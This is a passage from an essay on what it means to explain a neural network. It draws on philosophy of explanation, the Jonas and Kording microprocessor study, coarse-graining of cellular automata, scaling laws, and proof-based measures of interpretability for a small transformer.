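Salmon later proposed that explaining an event means tracing the causal processes and interactions that led to it. He counted a process as causal if it could carry a mark. A scuff on a baseball travels with the ball, but a distortion made at one point in a moving shadow's path disappears unless someone keeps renewing it. Networks pass this test because a change to an intermediate value affects the values computed from it in later layers. A record of all the intermediate values therefore traces a causal process, but it doesn't separate what mattered from what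 didn't.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes Michael Strevens's remedy. He starts with a complete causal derivation of an event, removes every premise it doesn't need, and weakens the rest as far as possible while they still imply the event. A complete derivation of how a window broke would include the exact path of the rock and the shape of every splinter. An explanation of why the window broke at all can omit most of these details, leaving only the factors that made a difference. By this standard, running a system provides material for an explanation, but most of the work of explaining is deciding what to leave out.

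Many philosophers who explain things by their mechanisms want as much relevant detail as possible. Carl Craver, for example, calls a famous model of the nerve impulse a "mechanism sketch" because it did not specify how molecules open and close the channels in the cell membrane. But the detail has to be relevant, and Craver and others also expect a mechanism to have organised parts that produce the behaviour together. Someone with a log of 14 billion operations would still have to find those parts.

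### Growing a pattern

In *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science* (1999), Epstein states his motto for the social sciences as "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence". He directs it against economists who explain a social pattern by showing that it is an equilibrium, meaning that no one could gain by being the only person to change their behaviour. That may explain why the pattern persists, but not how people arrived at it. Epstein wants a model that starts with plausible individuals following plausible rules and produces the pattern in a reasonable time.

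Epstein considers growing a pattern necessary for explaining it, but he explicitly denies that it is sufficient. One of his examples is a mathematical procedure that draws a very lifelike fern. It draws the tip first, then a few outer branches, eventually a piece of root, and then more of the tip, which is not how ferns grow. A model that generates a pattern is therefore only what he calls a "candidate explanation".

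Epstein's main case is a model of the Anasazi, who farmed Long House Valley in Arizona from about 800 to 1300 and then left. The researchers reconstructed the water supply, the droughts and the possible maize harvest for each hectare and year. They placed simulated households where the real ones had been in 800 and let them choose homes and fields according to simple rules. The simulated population rose and fell at about the right times and crashed around 1300. But it was generally too large, and some simulated households always stayed. Epstein suggests that the environment does not fully explain why everyone left.

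Grüne-Yanoff argues in *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies* that the model does not explain the valley's history and might not do so even if it fitted perfectly. He contrasts it with car-crash simulations, which he accepts as explanations. Engineers divide a car into small cells, measure the properties of each cell, and use well-confirmed laws of motion to calculate how the force of the impact travels through the car. The result explains why a particular area of the windscreen broke.

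Nobody can confirm the rules for the Anasazi households in this way, because the society no longer exists and left no documents about how its members made decisions. The modellers relied on studies of other farming peoples, but small farming societies differ widely in how much they cooperate and share. Reproducing the settlement history doesn't confirm the rules either, because many other rules reproduce it about as well. For example, the modellers got similar results when they simulated individuals of different ages rather than households. A shortlist of two or three possible histories would be useful, but Grüne-Yanoff thinks a list of thousands hardly helps.

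Grüne-Yanoff does allow that such simulations can suggest what role some part of a system must play. In an early climate model, six well-accepted equations produced realistic winds for about four weeks of simulated time before the winds became chaotic. The modellers stabilised the model by assuming that the atmosphere's kinetic energy stays constant. This is false, since friction turns some of that energy into heat. The model therefore misdescribes the causes, but it suggests that something in the real atmosphere dampens instability. He calls this a potential functional explanation. He doesn't think the Anasazi model provides even that, because it includes nothing that would make the last households leave.

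This objection doesn't apply to a network if the person running it has its weights. The simulation then follows the same rules as the system, so a run is more like the crash simulation than the Anasazi model. The objection does apply if someone sees only a network's outputs and trains a second network to reproduce them. *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023) proposes a similar procedure for agent-based models, starting with the target pattern and evolving agents that generate it. Networks with identical outputs can compute them in different ways, so the second network would be only a possible explanation of how the first one works.

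By Epstein's standard, repeating a network's training would make the training procedure a candidate explanation of how its weights formed, because the weights grow from a random start. But he limits the standard to questions about how patterns form, so it doesn't cover how the finished weights produce their outputs.

### What-if questions

According to Woodward (1997), an explanation shows how an outcome systematically depends on conditions, so we can use it to work out how the outcome would have changed under a range of different conditions. This requires more than showing that the outcome was to be expected.

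Woodward (2000) requires an explanation of this kind to use a generalisation that correctly describes how one thing changes with another and that still holds when someone intervenes. The generalisation need not be a law of nature. This requirement rules out both counterexamples, because lengthening a flagpole's shadow would not make the flagpole taller, and John Jones would not get pregnant if he stopped taking the pills.

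The intervention only has to be possible in principle, which matters in astronomy or economics, where scientists can carry out few of them. With a network they can carry out nearly all of them. On the input (7, 2), the two-input network returns 7, and five more runs answer five what-if questions:

| Change | Output |
|---|---|
| b is 6 instead of 2 | 7 |
| b is 9 instead of 2 | 9 |
| a is 3 instead of 7 | 3 |
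| The unit subtracts b twice | 5 |
| The unit is missing | 2 |

These answers are all correct, but they probably don't amount to an explanation. Someone who has only the table can't tell what happens when b is 8.

A longer list, with the outputs for all 4,096 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 63, would include that case and answer every question about changing the inputs within that range. If explanations only had to answer many what-if questions, this list would be a very good explanation. But it doesn't cover the input 64 or any change to the network itself. The network that adds half the distance between the numbers to half their sum has the same list, yet it responds differently when the unit ReLU(a − b) is removed.

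Anyone who has the weights can extend the list by making any change to the inputs or the network and running it again, but being able to obtain these answers isn't enough to explain the network. If it were, the weights and a computer would together explain everything the network does, and Anthropic would have no reason to say that it doesn't understand its own models.

Woodward's word "systematically" counts against this reply, because he asks for the pattern in the answers and a run supplies one answer at a time. To work out what would have had to be different for the output to be 9, someone with only the list has to search it and will find 19 pairs. Someone who knows the pattern can say at once that one number would have had to be 9 and the other no larger. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts, so nobody could even write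 down the list to search.

A list of what-if answers is therefore best seen as evidence for an explanation. It becomes an explanation when somebody works out how the answers are related.

### Understanding without following every step

Some philosophers ask what it takes for a person to understand something, rather than what makes an explanation correct. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks propose that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Their example is a gas in a closed container. Anyone who pictures the gas as moving particles can see, without using numbers, that heating the gas makes the particles move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises.

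De Regt and Dieks's test requires people to recognize a theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Running a network consists entirely of exact calculation, so someone who can find out what the network does only by running it fails the test, however accurate the results are. But passing depends on the person's skill as well as on the theory, so a network that nobody finds intelligible today might become intelligible to people with better concepts.

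Paul Humphreys calls the obstacle epistemic opacity, meaning that a process's users cannot survey all the steps that matter to its result. A person checking one operation per second would need about 440 years to follow the 14 billion operations that a network with 7 billion weights performs to produce a single token. Each operation is open to inspection and easy to check, so the obstacle is the number of them.

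Johannes Lenhard argues that people can gain some understanding of a process despite this. In his example, physicists simulated a nickel tip touching a gold surface and then pulling away, and to their surprise the gold atoms formed a thin wire. Nobody could follow the calculation for all the atoms, but the physicists could vary the conditions, see what happened, and learn to anticipate and control the result. Lenhard considers this a practical kind of understanding. Many people who use language models every day have this kind of understanding of them, because they have learned which changes to a prompt tend to help.

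Jaakko Kuorikoski is more suspicious. He warns that working with a simulation can make people feel they understand more than they do. He would test their understanding by asking which what-if questions they can answer correctly. This is a useful check on Lenhard's physicists. If they can say what would happen with a different metal or a slower withdrawal without running the simulation again, they have learned something about the wire.

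More accurate simulations do not solve the problem. Bonini's paradox, named after Charles Bonini, who built a computer model of a business firm, is that a model of a complex system becomes harder to understand as it becomes more complete. Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener described the extreme case when they joked that the best material model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same cat. Simulating a neural network is a similar case because it reproduces the network exactly. The simulation therefore keeps all the detail that models usually omit to help people understand a system.

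Juan Durán argues that simulations can explain. In his view, the explanation comes from the model behind the simulation, meaning the equations and assumptions that the program implements. Researchers use these to explain the results of a run and can then extend the explanation to the real system. This works well when people wrote the equations and know what each term stands for. In a trained network, the corresponding model is the list of weights, and no one chose them to stand for anything. Durán's argument therefore applies to networks only if someone has already worked out what the weights do.

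Emily Sullivan argues that how much we can learn about the world from a machine-learning model depends more on how much evidence connects the model to its subject than on how transparent the model is. Doctors have independent evidence that the appearance of a mole is related to skin cancer, so a network that classifies photographs of moles can add to their understanding of the disease even if they can't follow its calculations. A network meant to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces has no comparable support, and making it transparent would not provide any.

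Sullivan's argument concerns what people can learn from a network about skin cancer or faces. When people want to understand the network itself, the simulation and its target carry out the same computation, so the connection between them is perfect and the obstacle she considers most important is absent. People still don't understand the network, so something else must be missing, and her argument gives no reason to rule out an overview of the steps.

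### A microchip that researchers could simulate exactly

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much researchers can learn about a system from perfect data and a perfect simulation. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers already understand, so they could check the results against how the chip works.

The chip was the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and the Atari games console. Another team had dissolved its casing in acid, photographed the chip under a microscope, and reconstructed all the connections between its 3,510 transistors. With this wiring diagram, a program could simulate the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".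 The simulation ran too slowly to play the games, so Jonas and Kording studied the first ten seconds of each game's start-up.

Students of computer science learn how such a processor works. It repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small stores inside the chip). The part that does arithmetic contains adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether their methods would lead towards a description like this.

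First, they disabled the transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first image. For 1,560 transistors, all three games failed. For 200, two games failed, and for 186, only one did. Disabling any of the others, about 45% of the total, had no effect on whether the games started.

A researcher who knew nothing else might conclude that some of the 186 transistors are "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this grossly misleading, because the transistors implement simple functions such as adding, which the games use differently. Every result correctly answered a what-if question, and the list was complete for single transistors and these three games, but it still suggested a false account of what the transistors do. Testing every pair as well would have taken about 6.2 million combinations per game, and might not have produced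 a better account.

The other analyses also found structure in the data:

| Analysis | What Jonas and Kording found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several distinct "types" | There is only one physical type, and the groups reflect a mixture of local and global wiring |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A strong relationship for a few transistors | The five they examined have no direct role in setting the brightness |
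| Comparing the activity of 64 transistors | Pairs are almost independent, but the whole group is not | The transistors interact in very simple ways |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms that resemble those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether past activity in one region helps to predict another | Several links between regions | Some links are real, but the method also found a false one and missed a real one |
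| Reducing all the activity to six signals | Some follow the chip's clock, and one follows its switching between reading and writing | Both are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

The fifth row illustrates why data from undisturbed runs often fit several explanations. If one region drives two others, the statistics can be the same as if the three formed a chain. Jonas and Kording correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. In Pitfall, however, they missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

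None of these methods recovered the cycle of reading, decoding and carrying out instructions, or the hierarchy of adders, gates and transistors. Jonas and Kording conclude that unlimited data is not enough to understand a system. They also say they could not have simulated the chip without its wiring diagram.

Jonas and Kording discuss most of their study's limits themselves. They used the methods naively, and they observed the chip for only a few seconds as three games started up, which uses only part of what the chip can do. They think disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had performed the same calculation at every step. OpenAI's tests on the few units that close a quotation support this, because the researchers learned a lot from removing parts of a network when they studied one narrow task. Better theories would also have helped, because a researcher who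 suspects that a chip contains adders can search for them. If Jonas and Kording had not already known about adders, their methods would not have led them to look for one.

The chip does have a clear explanation at every level, because engineers designed it that way. Complete data and an exact simulation did not reveal that explanation, so failing to find one for a network is weak evidence that none exists. But the comparison is only partly reassuring. A small team designed the chip in modules over a few years, and a trained network, whose internal structure nobody designed, may not divide into parts as neatly.

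### Why the two-input network returns 7

On Hempel and Oppenheim's account, a forward pass of the two-input network on (7, 2) explains why the output is 7, but not why the network returns the larger number for every pair (a, b). Explaining that would require an argument covering two cases, a ≥ b and a < b. This argument is also a derivation, but it does not take a particular input as a premise.

Strevens would not be satisfied with the run as an explanation of even the single output, because its premise that b is 2 is stronger than necessary. The output is 7 for any b up to 7, since the unit subtracts b and the output adds it back. In the run, 2 appears twice like any other number, so someone has to notice that its exact value makes no difference.

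The run easily meets Epstein's requirement, since it generates the output by the network's own rules. These rules are known exactly, so Grüne-Yanoff's objection to the Anasazi model does not apply. The network does less well by a standard for functional explanations that Grüne-Yanoff borrows from the philosopher Robert Cummins. According to Cummins, analysing an ability into simpler ones is more interesting the more the simpler ones differ in kind from the original. ReLU returns the larger of its input and 0, so the explanation reduces comparing any two numbers to comparing one number with 0, which is simpler but not very different.

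Woodward would want to know how the output depends on the inputs. As long as b is no larger than a, the output equals a, and changing b has no effect. If b is larger than a, the output equals b. If the unit is missing, the output equals b whatever a is. These three sentences cover infinitely many changes, including all those in the earlier table except the doubled subtraction.

De Regt and Dieks would ask whether someone can see such things without calculating. A person who understands the formula can see, without knowing either input, that adding the same amount to both adds that amount to the output, because the difference between the inputs stays the same.

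The network has only three operations, so it is not opaque in Humphreys's sense. But a person can follow all three on the input (7, 2) without realising that the network always returns the larger number. Being able to follow every step is therefore not enough to understand even a network this small.

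## Predicting broad features when exact prediction has no shortcut

Nobody knows a quick way to find the colour of a distant cell in Rule 30's centre column. But anyone who has seen the counts for the first billion cells would expect about half of the next billion to be black. Philosophers and physicists have argued about how much can be predicted this way when there is no shortcut to predicting the details, and about whether such predictions explain anything.

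### Weak emergence

A tornado consists only of air and water molecules, yet it seems to behave as a thing in its own right. Philosophers call such behaviour emergent. Some mean that the whole has causal powers that its parts do not give it, an idea that Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, finds "uncomfortably like magic". Under his more modest notion, a large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the rule that governs the parts and from external conditions, such as the starting state, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step.

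One of his examples is the R pentomino, a pattern of five live cells in the Game of Life. Some patterns grow for ever, such as "glider guns", which keep sending out gliders. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether the R pentomino also grows for ever is to run it. After 1,103 steps it settles into a stable state that fits into 51 by 109 cells. By contrast, anyone can see without a simulation that a square of four live cells never changes.

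The definition does not depend on human limits, because someone who could calculate far faster than we can would still have to simulate. Bedau admits that he has no proof of this for the R pentomino, and that there may be none, but he thinks the evidence is strong enough. Wolfram is in the same position with Rule 30. Tabatabaei Ghomi quotes a passage from *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* in which Bedau identifies weakly emergent systems with Wolfram's irreducible ones. In *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, Bedau (2008) argues that the parts do explain the whole, but that the explanation is incompressible because it has to follow the causes from one local interaction to the next.

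Weakly emergent behaviour can still obey simple laws. In general, the only way to tell whether a given starting pattern in the Game of Life will soon produce a glider is to run it. But by running many random patterns and counting how many produce gliders, one can estimate the probability that a new random pattern will produce one. Bedau finds that most random patterns do.

He also describes a simulation by Norman Packard in which creatures search for food and pass on their search strategies, along with the rate at which those strategies mutate. Because too much mutation destroys good strategies and too little prevents new ones, the researchers expected the rate to evolve to a value in between. It did, settling at roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. They also expected the rate to rise if new strategies suddenly became more valuable. When they scrambled every creature's strategy at step 333,333,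 the rate rose sharply and later fell back. They had predicted the direction of the change even though they could not predict what any creature would do.

Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, seeks firmer support for Bedau's claim that some processes need simulation no matter who is predicting them. He relies on a theorem by Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis about a group of simple machines that all receive the same signal, 0 or 1, at each step. The next signal depends on how many machines are in each state. A program can predict the system in polynomial time if the rule for the signal treats all states alike, but prediction is PSPACE-complete if the rule singles out particular states, meaning it is among the hardest problems a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Huneman concludes that the distinction between the two kinds of system is objective. The distinction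 depends on the unproved assumption that some problems solvable with polynomial memory need more than polynomial time, and the theorem concerns worst-case difficulty.

Huneman also wants to exclude noise, because an irreducible process can produce a random-looking jumble that few people would call emergent. He therefore singles out processes with regular larger-scale structure, such as regions with a repeating pattern and "particles" that move between them and collide. Programs can search for this structure automatically, and one found none in Rule 22 when the rule was run from a random row. Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* adds a similar condition to Bedau's definition, requiring that the large-scale states have a shorter description.

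### Replacing blocks of cells with single cells

Physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure and ignore the individual molecules. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for comparable descriptions of cellular automata. Their procedure, called coarse-graining, has four steps:

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
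2. Choose a mapping that turns each block into a single cell. It has to map some different blocks to the same colour, so it loses information.
3. For every possible set of three neighbouring blocks, run the automaton for N steps and record what the middle block becomes.
4. Check whether the middle block's new colour depends only on the colours of the three original blocks. If it does, this gives the rule of a new automaton. If not, try another mapping or block size.

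When the check succeeds, the new automaton predicts the mapped colours exactly for every starting row. It also takes less computation. With blocks of three, it has a third as many cells and needs a third as many steps.

Rule 146 shows how this works. It makes a cell black if the three cells above it are all black, or if only the left or only the right one is. The resulting patterns look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld used blocks of three and mapped a block to black only if all its cells were black. In this example, the cells outside the five blocks start out white:

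```
step   Rule 146               mapped
 0     .#. ### ### ### #.#    .###.
 1     #.. .## ### ### ...
 2     .#. #.# ### ##. #.#
 3     ... ... ### #.. ...    ..#..
```

The mapped row follows Rule 128, under which a cell is black only if all three cells above it were black. This always works, because three neighbouring cells can only all turn black if the five cells above them were black. Suppose the first of the three came from white, white, black. The cells above the second would then begin with white, black, and Rule 146 never turns such a triple black. If the first came from black, white, white, the second would have to come from white, white, black, and the third would then fail for the same reason. So three black cells require five black cells one row earlier, seven two rows earlier and nine three rows earlier. Those nine are the block itself and its two neighbours.

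Rule 128 has an obvious shortcut. A block is black after 1,000 steps of Rule 128, which correspond to 3,000 steps of Rule 146, only if that block and the 1,000 blocks on each side were all black at the start. But the shortcut predicts only the solid black blocks, which soon disappear from most random rows, and not the disorder in the other blocks. Changing a single one of those other blocks can alter more and more of Rule 146's pattern without ever affecting the mapped row.

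A good mapping keeps the features people care about. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in which a black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is free. Israeli and Goldenfeld's *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* maps each block of two cells to a single cell with one of three colours, depending on whether the block contains no car, one car or two. The new automaton omits the positions of individual cars but still shows empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

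Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to coarse-grain all 256 of the simplest rules and succeeded with 240. They could check every mapping to two colours only for blocks of up to four cells, because the number of mappings grows from 14 for blocks of two to 65,534 for blocks of four and more than four billion for blocks of five. They also used a method that starts by merging two kinds of block and merges more only where necessary.

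The 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld failed to coarse-grain are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror-image and colour-swapped versions. They suspect that more computing power would have helped. Rule 154 is much more orderly than the other three, so a rule can be hard to coarse-grain without being complicated.

Rule 110 can be coarse-grained even though it is universal. It can never produce the sequence white, black, white, black, white, so this sequence can appear only in the starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld mapped that block to black and all other five-cell blocks to white. The result is Rule 0, which turns every cell white after one step. It correctly predicts only that the sequence never appears after the starting row, and they concede that this prediction is trivial.

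Other mappings of Rule 110 save some work without making it easy to predict. Using blocks of 12 cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld eliminated 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks by merging blocks whose differences had no lasting effect.

Albert and Culik designed a universal automaton with 14 colours but left part of its rule open. Israeli and Goldenfeld completed the rule by letting cells keep their colour in the unspecified cases. Blocks of two cells then map to an automaton with four colours in which nothing ever changes. This simpler automaton correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores everything more complicated. So a universal system can have large-scale features that are easy to predict, although the researchers' choice of how to complete the rule helped in this case.

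Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity. They also argue, based on experiments with thousands of random rules, that almost every automaton can be coarse-grained if the blocks are large enough. Many of these coarse-grainings are trivial, like Rule 110's. The figure of 240 out of 256 therefore shows that predictable features are common, but not that they include the ones people want to know about.

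### Ghomi's objection

Tabatabaei Ghomi uses results like these to argue that an irreducible process need not be unpredictable. His first premise is that irreducibility, however one defines it, rules out prediction only for all cases at once, over unlimited time or with perfect precision. He goes through the possible definitions:

| What "irreducible" might mean | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
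|---|---|---|
| Subject to the halting problem | One program that is right about every case | Many programs, each right about a broad class of cases |
| No formula for the nth state | Jumping straight to that state | A faster step-by-step program |
| No program whose running time grows more slowly | Large savings as runs become longer without limit | Faster prediction of runs of limited length |
| NP-hard, like finding the shortest route through many towns | A fast, exact method for every case, as far as anyone knows | Fast approximate answers |

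Approximate answers can be easy to get. Ghomi mentions an experiment in which an amoeba found reasonably short routes in time that grew only in proportion to the number of towns.

The second premise is that scientific predictions never meet such standards. Measurements contain noise, computers usually store numbers with 7 to 16 digits, small errors grow, many laws give only probabilities, and every model has a limited scope. People still call many of these predictions successful. A process can therefore be irreducible but still predictable by the standards scientists use.

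Ghomi supports the second premise with the Brier score, which meteorologists use to grade forecasts. For each possible outcome, the score takes the difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it did not) and squares it. It adds these squares and averages the totals over all forecasts. With two possible outcomes, 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. Suppose it rains on ten days in a row:

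| Forecaster | Days with the right forecast | Stated confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archangel | 10 | 100% | 0 |
| Cautious | 6 | 60% | 0.48 |
| Bold | 6 | 90% | 0.66 |
| Demon | 0 | 100% | 2 |

Cautious and Bold predict rain on the same days, but Bold scores worse because its predictions are too confident. A forecaster who said 50% every day would score 0.5, which is slightly worse than Cautious but better than Bold.

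The argument shows that irreducibility doesn't by itself make a process unpredictable. But scoring predictions on a scale doesn't guarantee that any of them will score well. For a distant centre cell of Rule 30, the best forecast anyone can make without running the automaton is a 50% chance of black, which scores 0.5. A single cell has no approximate colour, so the only known options are to compute it or guess.

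### Replies open to Bedau and Huneman

Ghomi presents Bedau with a dilemma. If weak emergence means that nobody can derive a system's state completely and accurately without simulation, then every physical system is weakly emergent, because no scientific prediction is complete and perfectly accurate. The concept then doesn't distinguish some physical systems from others. If Bedau accepts less than perfect predictions, an irreducible system may still be predictable without simulation. How good a prediction must be to count then depends on what people want to know, so emergence is no longer an objective feature of the system.

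The first half of the dilemma is convincing for tornadoes but not for cellular automata. We can predict Rule 90 exactly without simulating it but, as far as anyone knows, we can't do this for the centre column of Rule 30, so demanding exact answers does separate some automata from others. The same is true of neural networks, which also give exact results once the arithmetic is fixed.

Bedau can also point out that his definition applies to one large-scale state at a time, such as whether the R pentomino stops growing, and never required predicting every detail. His law about gliders shows that he allowed for statistical predictions from the beginning. But there may be a shortcut for predicting large-scale states even when there is none for predicting individual cells, as Albert and Culik's automaton shows. Bedau would therefore need separate evidence for each state and could not rely on the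 irreducibility of the process as a whole.

Another option is to treat emergence as a matter of degree, as Bedau later suggested. Paul Hovda proposed measuring it by how much simulation a derivation needs, but acknowledged that the amount depends on the formal language and on what counts as a step. Ghomi concludes that such a measure partly reflects arbitrary choices.

Huneman's account of emergence combines unpredictable details with predictable regularities. Ghomi objects that irreducibility guarantees only that the details cannot be predicted perfectly, which is true of every natural phenomenon. He is more sympathetic to a version in which a phenomenon is more emergent the more coarse-graining it needs to become predictable, but he doubts that anyone can define this without arbitrary choices. Huneman (2012), in *Determinism, predictability and open-ended evolution*, distinguishes the details,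 which are objectively unpredictable, from the qualitative features, which researchers can still predict by comparing simulations with different settings.

Israeli and Goldenfeld offer something close to the graded version for automata. They drew a diagram with an arrow from each rule to the rules that coarse-grain it. The arrows never led from a simple rule to a complicated one, so the diagram partially ranks the rules by complexity. Many rules have several valid mappings, however. The system determines which broad descriptions work, but Israeli and Goldenfeld accept that which of them matters depends on the person asking.

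### Scaling laws

Language models also have broad features that developers can estimate without computing the details. One is the average loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 2.30 for one tenth.

A scaling law is a formula that relates the average loss to the size of the model and the amount of training text. A common form is

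loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large both became. Developers train a series of small models, choose the five constants (E, A, B, α and β) that fit the results best, and then calculate the loss of a much larger model before training it.

This resembles Bedau's law about gliders more than it resembles the step from Rule 146 to Rule 128. People find scaling laws by observing many training runs, not by deriving them from the rule that updates the weights. They have no guarantee that the formula holds outside the range they fitted. Invented numbers show how this can go wrong:

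| Size relative to the smallest model | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if it can never fall below 1 | 3.00 | 2.60 | 2.28 | 2.02 | 1.66 |
| Loss if it can fall towards 0 | 3.00 | 2.62 | 2.28 | 1.99 | 1.51 |

The two formulas differ by less than 0.02 for the three smallest models. If repeated training runs vary by that much, we can't tell from those models which formula is right. For a model 100,000 times as large as the smallest, the difference is more than 0.14, and it keeps growing with model size. A law fitted to one network design or one kind of training text may also fail for another.

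Even an accurate forecast of the average loss doesn't show what a model is good at, because models with different strengths can have the same loss. For example, a model that gives the correct token a probability of one half twice in a row has an average loss of 0.69. So does a model that gives the first correct token a probability of one and the second a probability of one quarter.

A smooth fall in the loss does not imply a smooth rise in what a model can do. Suppose a task requires 100 correct steps and errors are independent. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% in 90%. Someone who had tested only the first model might well conclude that models of this kind could not do the task.

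### Predicting success on a task

A developer can estimate whether a finished model could do a particular task, without running the model, by training a separate predictor on records of the model's earlier successes and failures. The predictor takes a description of the task and returns a probability of success. Speculative decoding uses a small model to predict a large model's next token, but this predictor must estimate the outcome of a whole attempt, which may take thousands of tokens.

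Because of the halting problem, no predictor can be right about every task for idealised models that write without limit, but one could still be right about most of the tasks that people set. The Brier score measures how good a predictor is, but the result needs a suitable comparison. If a model succeeds on 60% of tasks, a predictor that always answers "60%" scores 0.48 without reading any task descriptions. A predictor that uses the descriptions to sort the tasks into an easy half, where the model succeeds 90% of the time, and a hard half, where it succeeds 30% of the time, scores 0.30, so only the improvement from 0.48 to 0.30 comes from the descriptions.

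Such a predictor can also fail on unfamiliar tasks. Suppose a new set of tasks resembles the easy half, but each contains a catch, and the model succeeds on only 30% of them. The predictor still predicts 90% and now scores 1.14, far worse than if it had always predicted 50%. It can miss the catch because the task description may omit it, though running the model would reveal it.

### Whether these laws explain anything

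Wolfram worries that regularities in aggregate measures may reveal nothing about how a network processes information. The two networks that return the larger of two numbers support his concern. They work in different ways, but both are always right, so every measure of average error gives them the same score.

A scaling law can still help explain why one model has a lower average loss than another, though not why either model completed a particular sentence as it did. By Woodward's standard, an explanation lets us answer what-if questions. If a scaling law holds when developers change the amount of training text, they can use it to predict how the average loss would change.

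Leaving out details can even be an advantage. Bedau notes that a step-by-step derivation can be so full of accidental detail that it hides a simpler explanation that applies to many different systems. Bedau's example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods, which omits almost everything about real towns and assumes only that people notice their neighbours' social class and prefer neighbours of their own class. Those two assumptions are enough to produce segregation, and researchers can check whether real people fit them.

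Schelling's model includes a reason for the pattern. So does the mapping from Rule 146 to Rule 128, which shows why three black cells need five above them. A formula fitted to the losses of small models may predict just as well within the range where people have tested it, but it includes no reason for the pattern, so someone who has only the formula cannot tell which changes to a network would make the formula fail.

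## Explanations that cost less than running the network on every input

A two-line argument replaced thousands of runs of the two-input network. Gross and colleagues measured how much computation an explanation can save in trained networks. They used what they knew about a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy, then counted the operations needed to check the proof. A good explanation should give a short proof and a high bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a way to assess both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

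### A guaranteed accuracy for finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from a different random start, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one layer with a single attention head. Running a network on all 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, which averages 99.92% across the networks, but takes about 140 trillion operations per network by the researchers' estimate. An empty proof requires no computation but shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%.

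To find an explanation in between, the researchers examined how one network works. Its attention score for a number rises by about 1.24 when the number increases by one. Attention takes the exponential of the score, so 50 gets about 3.4 times as much weight as 49, and far more than 30. The network then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so the largest number dominates the output. The order of the numbers has little effect. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of inputs. The other 150 networks work the same way.

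This knowledge makes most of the runs unnecessary. For example, the input 12, 30, 50, 20 has 50 as its largest number and 20 as its last. Because attention forms a weighted average, the result for this input lies between the results for simpler inputs that keep those two numbers, such as 12, 12, 50, 20 and 30, 30, 50, 20. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on all simpler inputs of this kind, it is also right on the original. A simpler input contains at most three different numbers, so at most a few times 64^3 = 262,144 cases need checking. This "cubic" proof takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an accuracy of 95.31% on average.

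Even shorter proofs check only pairs of numbers. They find the worst effect of each pair separately and add these up, although the worst effects may never occur together. Suppose the right answer's lead over its rivals is the sum of two parts, which are 5 and −4 if the largest number is 40, and −4 and 5 if it is 50. The lead is 1 in both cases, but adding the worst value of each part gives −8, so the proof has to count these inputs as errors.

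The researchers found a remedy for cases where the second part depends mostly on a number that also affects the first. For each value of that number, they move the average of the second part into the first before looking for the worst case. In the example, the first part becomes 1 in both cases and the second becomes 0, which gives the correct lead. In the real networks, this step doubled the guaranteed accuracy without noticeably lengthening the proof:

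| What the proof checks | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% | 16,000 |
| Pairs, after moving the averages | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Pairs, without moving the averages | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The last column is the researchers' measure of what an explanation leaves out. It counts the values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the explanation is correct. Running the network on every input explains nothing, so it leaves 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion values.

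Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, including 100 variants of those that check pairs. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees and relied on more knowledge of the mechanism. Proofs of the same length gave stronger guarantees for networks that fitted the explanation better. For example, some strategies assume that attention depends only on the size of the number, and they tended to guarantee higher accuracy for networks where this was closer to true.

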